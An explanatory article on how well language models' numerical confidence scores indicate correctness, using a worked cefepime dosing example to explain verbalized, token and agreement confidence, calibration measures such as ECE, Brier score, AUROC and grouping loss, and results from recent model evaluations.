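# How well numerical confidence scores from language models tell professionals what to rely on

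## What a confidence percentage is and what it claims

A confidence score is a number, usually a percentage, that a system attaches to an answer to indicate how likely the answer is to be correct. Meteorologists were checking percentage forecasts against the weather by 1950, before chatbots existed. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can now give a confidence score for almost any answer, and doctors, lawyers, teachers and engineers see these scores when deciding which answers to accept and which to check.

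A hospital pharmacist might need to choose a dose of cefepime, an antibiotic that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, for a 25-year-old woman weighing 60 kg. Her kidneys have suddenly failed, and she has passed no urine for 24 hours. Too small a dose may leave her infection untreated, and too large a dose can damage her nervous system. The pharmacist asks a chatbot, which recommends 2 g every 12 hours and says it is "90% confident". The pharmacist must decide whether to act on the answer or check it first.

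The patient's case comes from *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026), which tested six freely available chatbots on her case and two others between July and September 2025. The researchers did not ask for percentages, so the dose and the 90% here are illustrations, but the rest of the pharmacist's problem comes from the paper.

### Where the number comes from

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. The software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

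p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The same question can produce different answers because of the random draw. Hambrick and colleagues each gave one chatbot the same prompts three times, opening a new browser session in between. The highest daily dose exceeded the lowest by 50% on average for OpenEvidence, a chatbot built for clinicians, and by 469% for ChatGPT.

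This procedure gives every token a probability, but it does not determine whether the finished answer is true. Users and developers usually get a confidence score for the answer in one of three ways.

The simplest way to get a confidence percentage from a model is to ask for one. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to answer medical exam questions by letter and then rate their confidence from 0 to 100. A number obtained this way is called verbalized confidence. The model generates it token by token, just as it generates its answer.

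Token confidence instead uses the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. For a multiple-choice question, it can be the probability of the chosen letter. For a longer answer, multiplying the token probabilities gives a product that shrinks with every extra token, so researchers often take the geometric mean, which is the product raised to the power 1/T, where T is the number of tokens.

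The remaining method is to ask the question many times and count how often the same answer comes back. A program or another model has to check which answers match, because the same dose can be written as "2 g every 12 hours" or "2,000 mg twice daily".

Invented figures for the pharmacist's question show how much the results can differ. Suppose the model wrote "2 g every 12 hours" as five tokens with probabilities of 0.60, 0.98, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.99. Suppose also that when asked the question ten more times, the model gave this dose six times, four times in exactly these words and twice in different words.

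| Source of the score | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | The model writes a number when asked | 90% |
| Token confidence, whole answer | 0.60 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.99 | 39% |
| Token confidence, adjusted for length | Fifth root of that product | 83% |
| Agreement among samples | 6 of 10 attempts give the same dose | 60% |

All three figures are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. The 39% is the probability of one exact wording, so it leaves out the attempts that gave the same dose in other words. The 83% is an average per token, and the easy tokens ("g", "every", "hours") raise it even though the model gave much lower probabilities to the two numbers that matter. The 60% measures how stable the answer is.

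Verbalized confidence is harder to interpret because no formula defines it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues investigated where the number comes from in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They copied the model's internal activity at the position just after a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence case. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The activity at that position also accounted for much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain. The stated number therefore seems to come from a separate evaluation of the answer, which may or may not be accurate, rather than from a readout of token probabilities.

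Each score also depends on conditions that a user never sees. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. The average token confidence was 0.149 when the answers followed a bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them. Verbalized confidence also changes, though less. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models to rate the same answers again, changing only the wording of the request, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. Their study covered just 99 questions, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

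Agreement has a different weakness because a model can repeat the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family on graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is now an old model and the questions were hard, but with any model, if every attempt draws on the same misconception, more attempts add no independent evidence.

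The pharmacist will most likely see the verbalized kind. Kumaran and colleagues note that most deployed models do not expose token probabilities, and repeated sampling multiplies the computation needed for every question. Chatbots also signal doubt with words such as "probably" and "might". In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a second model score these hedges.

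### What "90%" asserts

When someone offers a percentage as the chance of being right, a score of 90% means that nine in ten answers with that score are correct, whatever the source of the score. Researchers call a system calibrated when this holds at every score it gives. In symbols, P(correct | score = p) = p.

A confidence percentage is a claim about a group of answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 70% and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its score does not show which answers are right. If the pharmacist's 90% score is calibrated, about ten of every hundred answers with that score are wrong, and the score alone cannot show whether the cefepime dose is one of them. A single case cannot test the claim, because even a calibrated system will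 sometimes give a wrong dose at 90%. Some people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) instead took a percentage to mean the share of the answer that was accurate.

A confidence percentage also doesn't show which kinds of questions it was measured on. Suppose a chatbot has given 1,000 answers a score of 90%, of which 900 concern routine prescriptions and 100 concern failing kidneys. If 846 of the routine answers and 54 of the kidney answers are right, the score matches the accuracy of the whole group, which is 90%. But on kidney questions like the pharmacist's, only 54% of the answers are right. A developer who tested the chatbot on exam questions could therefore honestly report good calibration and still mislead staff on a kidney ward.

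The meaning of a confidence score also depends on what counts as correct. Hambrick and colleagues compared the chatbots' doses with two references: their own consensus, based on the research literature and their clinical experience, and Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use. Claude's answers agreed with the consensus 69.3% of the time and with Lexicomp 27.7% of the time. Microsoft Copilot's answers agreed with each reference 69.3% of the time. The study used three cases, so these percentages are rough, but the gap for Claude is wide enough to matter. A confidence score of 70% for Claude's answers would have nearly matched their accuracy if the consensus was the standard, but would have been far too high if Lexicomp was.

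In scoring the answers, the researchers also chose to give partial credit when a chatbot had the right daily total but a different interval or infusion time, and to leave out the initial loading dose because the literature reports it inconsistently. A chatbot's reply can include a loading dose, a maintenance dose, an interval and a rationale, and a single "90%" beside it does not show which of these it covers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard this as an open problem for all free-form answers. What a percentage claims is clearest when the question has one checkable answer, which is why Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) consider only such questions in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*.

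A person or program must then apply the definition, and some do so better than others. Kidney specialists, clinical pharmacologists, intensivists and pharmacists judged the dosing answers, and they settled the reference by discussion. Most tests of confidence scores involve far too many answers for experts to discuss. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), an early broad test of verbalized confidence, used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to decide whether an answer matched the reference. Simple text matching costs even less, but it also makes mistakes. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that their matching program had marked wrong. They found several correct ones, including "Hazell" where the reference had "James Hazell", and one case in which the reference was wrong. After they corrected these and dropped one disputed question, DeepSeek Flash's accuracy rose from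 86% to 91%. Such errors especially distort measurements of confidence, because a correct answer with a high confidence score looks like overconfidence if it is marked wrong.

In the dosing case, even ideal judges might not settle on one answer. Hambrick and colleagues point out that experts often recommend a range of doses. It is harder to say whether a percentage can express this openness, which is one of the kinds of uncertainty that a single number merges.

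### Confidence in an answer, uncertainty about a question

Confidence and uncertainty are worth distinguishing, although much of the field treats them simply as opposites. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) defines uncertainty as the spread of all the answers a model might give to a question. Uncertainty therefore depends only on the question, whereas confidence also depends on the particular answer. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the two terms mostly interchangeably, while acknowledging that some researchers distinguish them.

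A common measure of the spread is entropy, which is zero when every attempt gives the same answer and grows as the attempts scatter:

H = −Σ p(answer) × log₂ p(answer)

Six of the ten attempts at the cefepime question gave 2 g every 12 hours, so confidence in that answer, measured by agreement, is 60% regardless of how the other four answers are distributed. If those four all gave 1 g every 24 hours, the entropy is 0.97 bits, and the pharmacist has two candidate regimens to compare. If they gave four different doses, the entropy is 1.77 bits, and there is no clear alternative to the leading answer.

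A model can also be highly confident about a question that has no settled answer. *Rethinking the Uncertainty* (Beigi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "How many planets are in the universe?", which a model may answer very confidently although nobody knows. In a milder case from Lin and colleagues, a model asked in 2023 when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl could defensibly answer 2017 or 2018. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so a spread across those two answers would not be a sign of ignorance.

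Confidence is more useful than uncertainty about the question when judging a single answer. Lin and colleagues found that it more reliably indicated whether a particular response was correct. Professionals usually have to make this judgment, since the answer is already on the screen.

### The professional who reads it

A professional user here is someone who has training in the field, is answerable for the decision and can check the answer with some effort. A pharmacist meets all three conditions. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, a trial of an image-checking system rather than a language model, describes pharmacists as responsible for dispensing the correct medication. Hambrick and colleagues likewise hold that the clinician remains responsible when an AI recommendation contributes to harm. In *Large language model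 as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, pharmacists from two hospitals reviewed 91 prescribing-error scenarios with and without help from a language model.

A confidence score is useful because checking an answer is possible but takes time and resources. A chatbot answers within minutes, while a proper review of the dosing literature takes much longer and may require paid databases and colleagues from other specialties. A pharmacist who could check every answer effortlessly would do so and ignore the percentage. A patient at home can hardly check at all, so the percentage can do little more than reassure or alarm them.

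A confidence percentage could help a professional decide whether to check an answer. If a check would catch any error, it is worth doing when the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do outweighs the time lost to checking. When an answer really has a 90% chance of being right, that means checking if an uncaught error would be more than ten times as bad as the lost time. At a real 70%, the threshold is a little over three times. Nerve damage from an overdose far exceeds both thresholds, so the pharmacist should check the cefepime dose whatever percentage the chatbot gives. The check would matter because 2 g every 12 hours is 4 g a day, the bottom of a range that Copilot twice recommended for a patient passing no urine and that Hambrick and colleagues singled out as potentially excessive. The score could help more with the dozens of lower-stakes queries in a shift, when there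 is time to check only a few.

A confidence percentage can help professionals decide what to rely on only if it varies with the risk of error. In the dosing test, Claude acknowledged uncertainty in all 18 answers, which was candid but didn't show which answers most needed checking.

Whether the pharmacist should rely on the 90% therefore depends on whether the number is accurate for answers like this one, what it leaves out that a careful colleague would have mentioned, and what people do when they see it.

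## Measuring whether the percentage is right

Testing confidence scores requires a set of answers that someone has checked. Suppose a hospital pharmacy saves 1,000 of a chatbot's answers to dosing questions, along with their confidence scores, and a pharmacist looks up the correct dose for each. The figures are invented, and the example uses only two different scores to keep the arithmetic short.

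| Confidence score | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 480 | 120 | 80% |
| 70% | 400 | 280 | 120 | 70% |
| All answers | 1,000 | 760 | 240 | 76% |

The 70% score is calibrated because 70% of the answers with that score are right. The 90% score is ten points too high because only 80% of the answers with that score are right. Real systems usually produce more than two scores, and researchers condense the results into summary measures. Common measures can give different results for which of two systems has the better scores.

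### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between the stated score and the share of answers that are right. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by score, measure the gap in each bin, and weight each gap by the number of answers in the bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average score in bin|

For the pharmacy's chatbot, this is 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.70 − 0.70| = 0.06. On average, the score differs from the actual share of correct answers by six percentage points.

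ECE doesn't show whether each score is too high or too low. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports overconfidence, defined as the average score minus the overall share right. The pharmacy's chatbot has an average score of 82% and is right 76% of the time, so its overconfidence is also six points. The two measures differ when some scores are too high and others too low. If 340 of the 400 answers marked 70% had been right, that score would have been 15 points too low, ECE would have risen to 0.12 and overconfidence would have fallen to zero.

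A score that never varies, like the constant 70% in the earlier example, can have a perfect ECE and still be useless. If the chatbot had marked all 1,000 answers 76%, its ECE would be zero, because 76% of them are right.

### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier published a different measure in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

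Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (score − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A right answer marked 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. At 70%, a right answer adds 0.09 and a wrong one 0.49, so confident mistakes raise the score the most. The pharmacy's total is 480 × 0.01 + 120 × 0.81 + 280 × 0.09 + 120 × 0.49 = 186, and dividing by 1,000 answers gives a Brier score of 0.186.

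Squaring the distance has a useful consequence. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the system states s, the expected penalty is

q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on s, and the term before it is zero only when s equals q. A system therefore gets its best expected Brier score by stating the true chance for each answer. Statisticians call a measure with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. The blanket 76% shows that ECE does not have this property.

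The drawback is that a Brier score also reflects how hard the questions were to predict. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, point out that a score of 0.15 could be close to the best possible on one task and poor on another. A decomposition published by Allan Murphy in 1973 helps to separate these influences:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

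| Part | Formula | Pharmacy's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | Σ (share of answers with the score) × (score − share right at that score)² | 0.6 × 0.10² = 0.0060 |
| Resolution | Σ (share of answers with the score) × (share right at that score − overall share right)² | 0.6 × 0.04² + 0.4 × 0.06² = 0.0024 |
| Base uncertainty | overall share right × overall share wrong | 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.1824 |

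Calibration error in the Brier score is based on the same gaps between confidence and accuracy as ECE, but it squares them. Resolution measures how much the scores separate the answers into groups with different success rates, and higher resolution lowers the Brier score. Base uncertainty depends only on the system's overall accuracy, so changing the scores on these answers would not affect it.

The blanket 76% has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.1824, which is better than the chatbot's 0.186. The chatbot's two scores carry some information, which lowers its Brier score by 0.0024, but its overconfidence raises it by 0.0060. The pharmacy can easily fix this by relabelling every 90% as 80%, which removes the calibration error and brings the Brier score down to 0.180, better than either. Researchers call this relabelling recalibration, and it usually requires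 a batch of checked answers like the pharmacy's.

### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(right answer scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

The pharmacy's 760 right and 240 wrong answers form 182,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 57,600 of these, the right answer has 90% and the wrong one 70%. Another 91,200 pairs are ties, which count as half. AUROC is therefore (57,600 + 45,600) ÷ 182,400, or about 0.57, not far above the 0.5 of a coin toss. With the blanket 76%, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is exactly 0.5.

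AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the chatbot had written 20% and 10% instead of 90% and 70%, its AUROC would still be 0.57. Recalibration that preserves the order therefore cannot improve AUROC, as *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) notes. For the same reason, AUROC can assess ratings that aren't probabilities. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) uses it on models' ratings, from 1 to 10, of how much effort a task required, with the scale reversed so that high effort counts as a warning that the answer might be wrong. The paper also reports calibration error and resolution, because a high AUROC doesn't show whether answers scored 90% are right 90% of the time.

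### Errors hidden inside one score

Suppose the pharmacist sorts the 400 answers that the chatbot scored at 70% by patient, and finds that 180 of the 200 adult doses were right, but only 100 of the 200 paediatric doses were. Accuracy is 90% for adults and 50% for children, so the 70% score is calibrated overall but off by 20 points for each group. ECE doesn't detect this because the two errors cancel within the same bin.

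The resulting error is called grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues work from a decomposition that splits the Brier score differently from Murphy's:

Brier score = calibration error + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Grouping loss is the variance in the true chance of being right among answers that share a score, averaged over all the scores. For the pharmacy it is 0.4 × 0.20² = 0.016, more than twice the calibration error of 0.006. The remaining 0.164 is irreducible if dividing the answers further would not reveal different success rates.

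A calibrated score can be seriously misleading when grouping loss is large. Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe a cancer-risk score of 60% that is correct on average, although everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of another does. In an example from Dey and colleagues, a system gives every answer a confidence of 80%, and 80% of the answers are right, but in every wrong answer it has confused minutes with hours. Its ECE is zero, even though anyone who knew this pattern could pick out the errors.

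Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody can observe the true chance that a particular answer is right. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a way to estimate a minimum for it. An algorithm divides answers with the same score into groups that seem to have different success rates, and the researchers estimate how widely those rates vary. They then correct for variation that would arise by chance and for the effect of binning. Any variation that remains is grouping loss, though a better division might uncover more. If the pharmacist had sorted the 400 answers by day of the week, she would probably have found no difference and missed the gap between adults and children.

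Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, were the first to look for grouping loss in generative language models. They asked open models from the Llama and Mistral families almost 30,000 questions about people's birth years, the founders of companies and the composers of songs. In one analysis, they asked Mistral-7B for the birth years of 5,000 people and based the confidence score for each answer on its consistency with repeated attempts. The scores were close to the true success rates over the whole set and satisfactory for Americans and French people, but they were badly wrong for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Across the wider set of questions, the models were also more overconfident about obscure people, companies and songs than about well-known ones.

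Ordinary recalibration did little about this. For Mistral-7B's verbalized confidence on the composer questions, it cut calibration error from 94.66 to 0.04 on Chen and colleagues' scale, but grouping loss only from 9.55 to 9.13. Recalibrating separately within eight groups found by an algorithm cut grouping loss to 0.89. Ordinary recalibration sometimes made grouping loss worse, raising it from 4.67 to 8.83 for Llama-7B's consistency scores on the same questions. This can happen when recalibration gives the same new score to answers that previously had different ones. For example, replacing both of the pharmacy chatbot's scores with 76% raises grouping loss from 0.016 to 0.0184.

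These models were small by current standards, and the questions were about simple facts. Recalibrating by group brought no advantage on open-ended questions such as why the sky is blue. The problem also seems to shrink as models improve. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) found substantial grouping loss in language models' answers, but less in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

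Dey and colleagues show how much information a single score can leave out. They tested four small open models on yes-or-no questions about short passages, using a predictor that drew on the models' internal activity as well as their token probabilities. Its Brier score was 0.012 to 0.017 lower than when they reduced its predictions to a relabelling of token confidence. This difference is about the size of the grouping loss in the pharmacy example. The models contained information that no order-preserving change to the percentage could recover.

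For a specialist, grouping loss is ordinary miscalibration. A paediatric pharmacist sees only the paediatric answers, so half of the answers she receives at 70% are wrong, and she never sees the adult answers that balance the average. The ECE for her 200 answers is 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the whole set. Her colleague on an adult ward spends time checking answers that are scored at 70% but are right 90% of the time. Both need calibration figures for their own kind of case.

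Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within many groups of questions as well as overall. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applies it to language models. The method covers only the groups that a developer or an algorithm has identified. Melo and colleagues provide estimators that automatically find some overconfident and underconfident groups. A hospital could also break down its own results by age, organ function or drug class.

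### What a good percentage is worth

The earlier rule for when to check an answer amounts to a threshold. Let p be the true chance that the answer is right, c the cost of a check that always catches an error, and L the cost of an uncaught error. Checking is worthwhile when (1 − p) × L exceeds c, which means when

p < 1 − c/L

The talk *Uncertainty in the LLM era* (Varoquaux, 2025) traces the general form of the rule to Charles Elkan's 2001 work. Dey and colleagues use the same rule with the penalty for an error set to one.

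Suppose the pharmacy's questions are routine. A check takes 5 minutes, and any missed error is caught before it reaches a patient but takes 40 minutes to correct. The threshold is 1 − 5/40 = 87.5%, so a pharmacist who trusts the scores will accept the 600 answers marked 90% without checking. Since only 80% of them are right, corrections will take an average of 0.2 × 40 = 8 minutes per answer, compared with 5 for a check. The overconfidence therefore wastes 3 minutes per answer, or 30 hours over the 600.

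She will check all 400 answers marked 70%. This is right for the paediatric doses, where each check saves an average of 15 minutes. For the adult doses, skipping a check would lose an average of only 4 minutes, so each 5-minute check wastes 1 minute on average. The total waste over the 200 adult answers is a little more than three hours.

The grouping loss worsened the Brier score more than the overconfidence did, but it wasted only a ninth as much of the pharmacy's time. Varoquaux's talk explains that when a wrong percentage leads to the wrong decision, the loss is proportional to the distance between the true chance and the threshold. That distance is 7.5 points for the overconfident answers and 2.5 points for the adult doses, which at 40 minutes per error gives the 3 minutes and 1 minute above. A wrong percentage causes no loss if it is on the same side of the threshold as the true chance.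 The paediatric answers are right 20 points less often than their score suggests, but the pharmacist was going to check them anyway.

The value of a score therefore depends on the stakes as well as on its accuracy. The table compares four ways of scoring the same 1,000 answers. The last two columns show the total minutes spent checking answers and correcting missed errors. An error takes 40 minutes to correct in the first of these columns and 20 in the second, and the shorter time lowers the threshold to 75%.

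| Scores | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Minutes, 40 per error | Minutes, 20 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's own 90% and 70% | 0.06 | 0.186 | 0.57 | 6,800 | 4,400 |
| 76% for every answer | 0 | 0.1824 | 0.50 | 5,000 | 4,800 |
| Recalibrated to 80% and 70% | 0 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 5,000 | 4,400 |
| Recalibrated, with the 70% group split into 90% (adult) and 50% (paediatric) | 0 | 0.164 | 0.68 | 4,800 | 3,800 |

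When an error takes 40 minutes, relying on the chatbot's own scores takes longer than the 5,000 minutes needed to check everything without them. The blanket 76% does no harm, because it is below the threshold and leads the pharmacist to check everything. Even the best scores in the table save only 200 minutes. When an error takes 20 minutes, the threshold is between 70% and 80%, and the chatbot's overconfidence no longer matters. Its scores save 400 minutes compared with checking nothing, the best policy that ignores them. Separating adults from children raises the saving to 1,000 minutes.

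Small changes in scores near the threshold can also greatly change how many answers need review. Dey and colleagues recalibrated the scores of a small Qwen model on mathematics problems and applied the checking rule with a threshold of 90%. Recalibration lowered the highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, just below the threshold, so the share of answers accepted without review fell from 73% to zero. Across their experiments, a better Brier score did not reliably lead to better decisions about what to review.

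An organisation that has set a threshold can measure how well it works. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) uses coverage, the share of answers that the system handles without human review, and risk, the error rate among those answers. With the threshold at 87.5%, the pharmacy has a coverage of 60% and a risk of 20%, twice the 10% implied by the 90% label. The paper also computes a statistical bound on the true risk, since a low error rate in a small test may be luck.

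The rule applies when a check always catches the error. If a check catches only a fraction r of errors, the threshold becomes 1 − c/(rL). A pharmacist who catches 80% of errors when she checks should check answers with confidence scores below about 84%. This threshold is lower than before because each check catches fewer errors on average.

### Where the measurement goes wrong

Every measure described so far depends on sensible bins, enough answers, a readable score for each answer and agreement on which answers are right. Published results can fall short on any of these.

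Bins that are too wide let errors cancel. In the earlier variation, where 85% of the answers marked 70% were right, ECE was 0.12. Putting both scores into one wide bin would reduce it to zero. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that binning generally makes calibration error look smaller than it is, and show that it makes grouping loss look larger. Narrow bins can make calibration error look larger than it is, because each contains few answers. With ten answers in a bin, a perfectly calibrated score of 80% will miss the observed rate by about 10 points on average through chance. With 400 answers, the average miss is under 2 points. Michael and colleagues used ten equal bins and an eleventh for answers marked exactly 100%. Their set of law-school logic puzzles had 86 questions after cleaning, which is fewer than eight per bin if spread evenly.

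Language models make binning harder still because they favour a few round numbers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on one classification task, and that more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. Because of such ties, a pharmacist with time to check 500 of the 1,000 answers would start with the 400 marked 70%, but the scores would not help her choose the other 100. Ties also affect comparisons between methods. When Merdjanovska and colleagues plotted how accuracy changes as a system rejects more of its low-scoring answers, one method moved between first place and last depending on how they joined the points on the curve.

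Sample size matters just as much when a professional audits a system locally. Suppose the pharmacist checks 50 answers marked 90% and finds 40 right. The true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%, so she cannot tell whether it is below her threshold of 87.5%. If she checks 200 and finds 160 right, the range narrows to 74% to 85%, entirely below her threshold, and she knows that these answers need checking. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) recommends this kind of audit, using confidence scores only to sort outputs into groups and estimating each group's accuracy from a checked sample. The audit therefore works even when the scores are miscalibrated.

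Detecting a difference between two systems can require far more data. In simulations where the true differences were small, Dey and colleagues could never confirm an improvement using one standard type of guaranteed interval, even with 2,000 checked prompts. They also warn against treating several answers to the same question as independent, because those answers often share the same mistake. Asking 100 questions ten times each may provide little more information than asking them once.

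Some replies contain no readable score. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked small open models to answer questions and then state their confidence, using five formats. With one format, a program could extract a number from only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies on a task about the sentiment of film reviews, and from fewer than 5% on two other tasks. With most other formats, it could read at least 80%. Researchers usually drop replies without a score, so the reported calibration covers only the remaining answers. If a model tends to omit the number on harder questions, its calibration will look better than it is. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend publishing the share of readable replies for every task and format, because an average would hide a failure like Mistral's.

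Token confidence avoids the missing-number problem, but its value depends on which tokens are counted. Suppose a model is about to answer a multiple-choice question and gives the letter B a probability of 8%, the other letters 2% in total, and words such as "The" the remaining 90%. Its confidence in B is 8% if all tokens count, or 80% if only the letters do. Papers use the name ECE for results from either version. When Karmakar and Chatterjee computed both for 125 combinations of model, task and format, the two ECE values differed by 0.149 on average, or 0.114 after they corrected an inconsistency in how their own software identified the answer. Both averages are well above the 0.06 in the pharmacy example. In the most extreme case, the same model had an ECE of 0.891 by one method and 0.066 by the other.

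Grading the answers can be even less reliable. Karmakar and Chatterjee's software looked for the correct letter at the start of a reply or of its last line. When they asked the models to reason step by step, the models often put the letter in the middle of a sentence, and measured accuracy on a set of science questions fell to 14%. A program that searched for phrases such as "the correct answer is" measured 76% accuracy on the same replies.

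With free-text answers, ECE also depends on who judges them, just as the accuracy of the cefepime doses depended on the reference. Suppose the pharmacy had asked for treatment plans instead of doses, and a more lenient pharmacist accepted 60 of the 120 answers marked 90% that her colleague had rejected. ECE would drop from 0.06 to zero. An automatic judge does not settle such disagreements, and it also needs checking. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 of their automatic judge's decisions and agreed with all of them, but its error rate could still be up to about 6%. Those decisions concerned names and dates, which are much easier to judge than a treatment plan.

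Disagreement in human marks can be useful evidence. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) measures how much these marks vary among student answers with similar meanings, and treats greater variation as a sign that the answers are ambiguous. Dey and colleagues' version of the Brier score allows right and wrong to be replaced with a grade between 0 and 1. The percentage then predicts the average grade, so 70% could describe an essay that every examiner would give 0.7, or one that seven examiners in ten would pass and three would fail.

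## How accurate current models' percentages are

Language models' percentages usually give some indication of which answers are right, but most tests from late 2025 and 2026 show that they are too high, especially on hard questions. The error varies with the model, the subject and how the model is asked, so an error measured in one setting is a poor guide to the error in another.

### Recent models

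*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares models from six companies on question-answering tasks for AI agents. The table gives its results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol on the "clean" version of the test, rather than a version with buried evidence.

| Model | Confidence score | Answers | Average score | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0–59% | 1 | 40.0% | 100% |
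| Claude Fable 5 | 60–79% | 5 | 71.2% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80–89% | 20 | 86.2% | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90–100% | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 90–100% | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |

GPT-5.6-sol gave every answer a score of at least 90%. Its scores averaged 98.5%, which implies about two errors in 123 answers, but it made 21. Fable 5 made 13 errors, eight of them among the 26 answers it scored below 90%. A professional who checked only answers scored below 90% would have caught most of Fable 5's errors but none of GPT-5.6-sol's.

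Fable 5's scores were least accurate in the 80s, where the average score was 86% but only 65% of answers were right. Chance could partly explain seven errors in 20 answers, but the share right was again 65% among the 26 answers scored in the 80s in the version with buried evidence. Answers scored 90% or more were also right less often in that version (89%, down from 95%), although their average score fell by only one point. Both companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

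Recent models do much better on easy factual questions. Meyer and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on their 99 trivia questions, and each answered more than 90% correctly. Sonnet's verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.048 and an AUROC of 0.937, while DeepSeek's had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.956. The AUROC figures are based on eight errors by one model and nine by the other, so a few different answers could change them noticeably.

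Models of the same period can differ widely in how accurate their confidence scores are. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests models on a private set of multiple-choice questions and grades their stated confidence with the Brier score. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result, 0.103, and its stated confidence was lower than its accuracy on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, and its stated confidence clustered either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Two models beat the human tester, but one tester is weak evidence of how models compare with people. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally improved results, but newer models were not always better calibrated.

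How often a model guesses, which some testers report as a "hallucination rate", does not show whether its percentages are accurate. Suppose two models face 100 questions and each can answer only 20 correctly. One answers all 100 and marks every answer 20%. It guesses on 80 questions, yet it is perfectly calibrated. The other declines 70 questions, gets 20 of the remaining 30 right and marks all 30 answers 95%. It guesses on only 10 questions, but its scores are about 28 points too high because only 67% of its answers are right.

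### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael and colleagues examined the effect of difficulty in a preregistered study, committing to their analyses in advance. They gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and 79% of their answers were correct.

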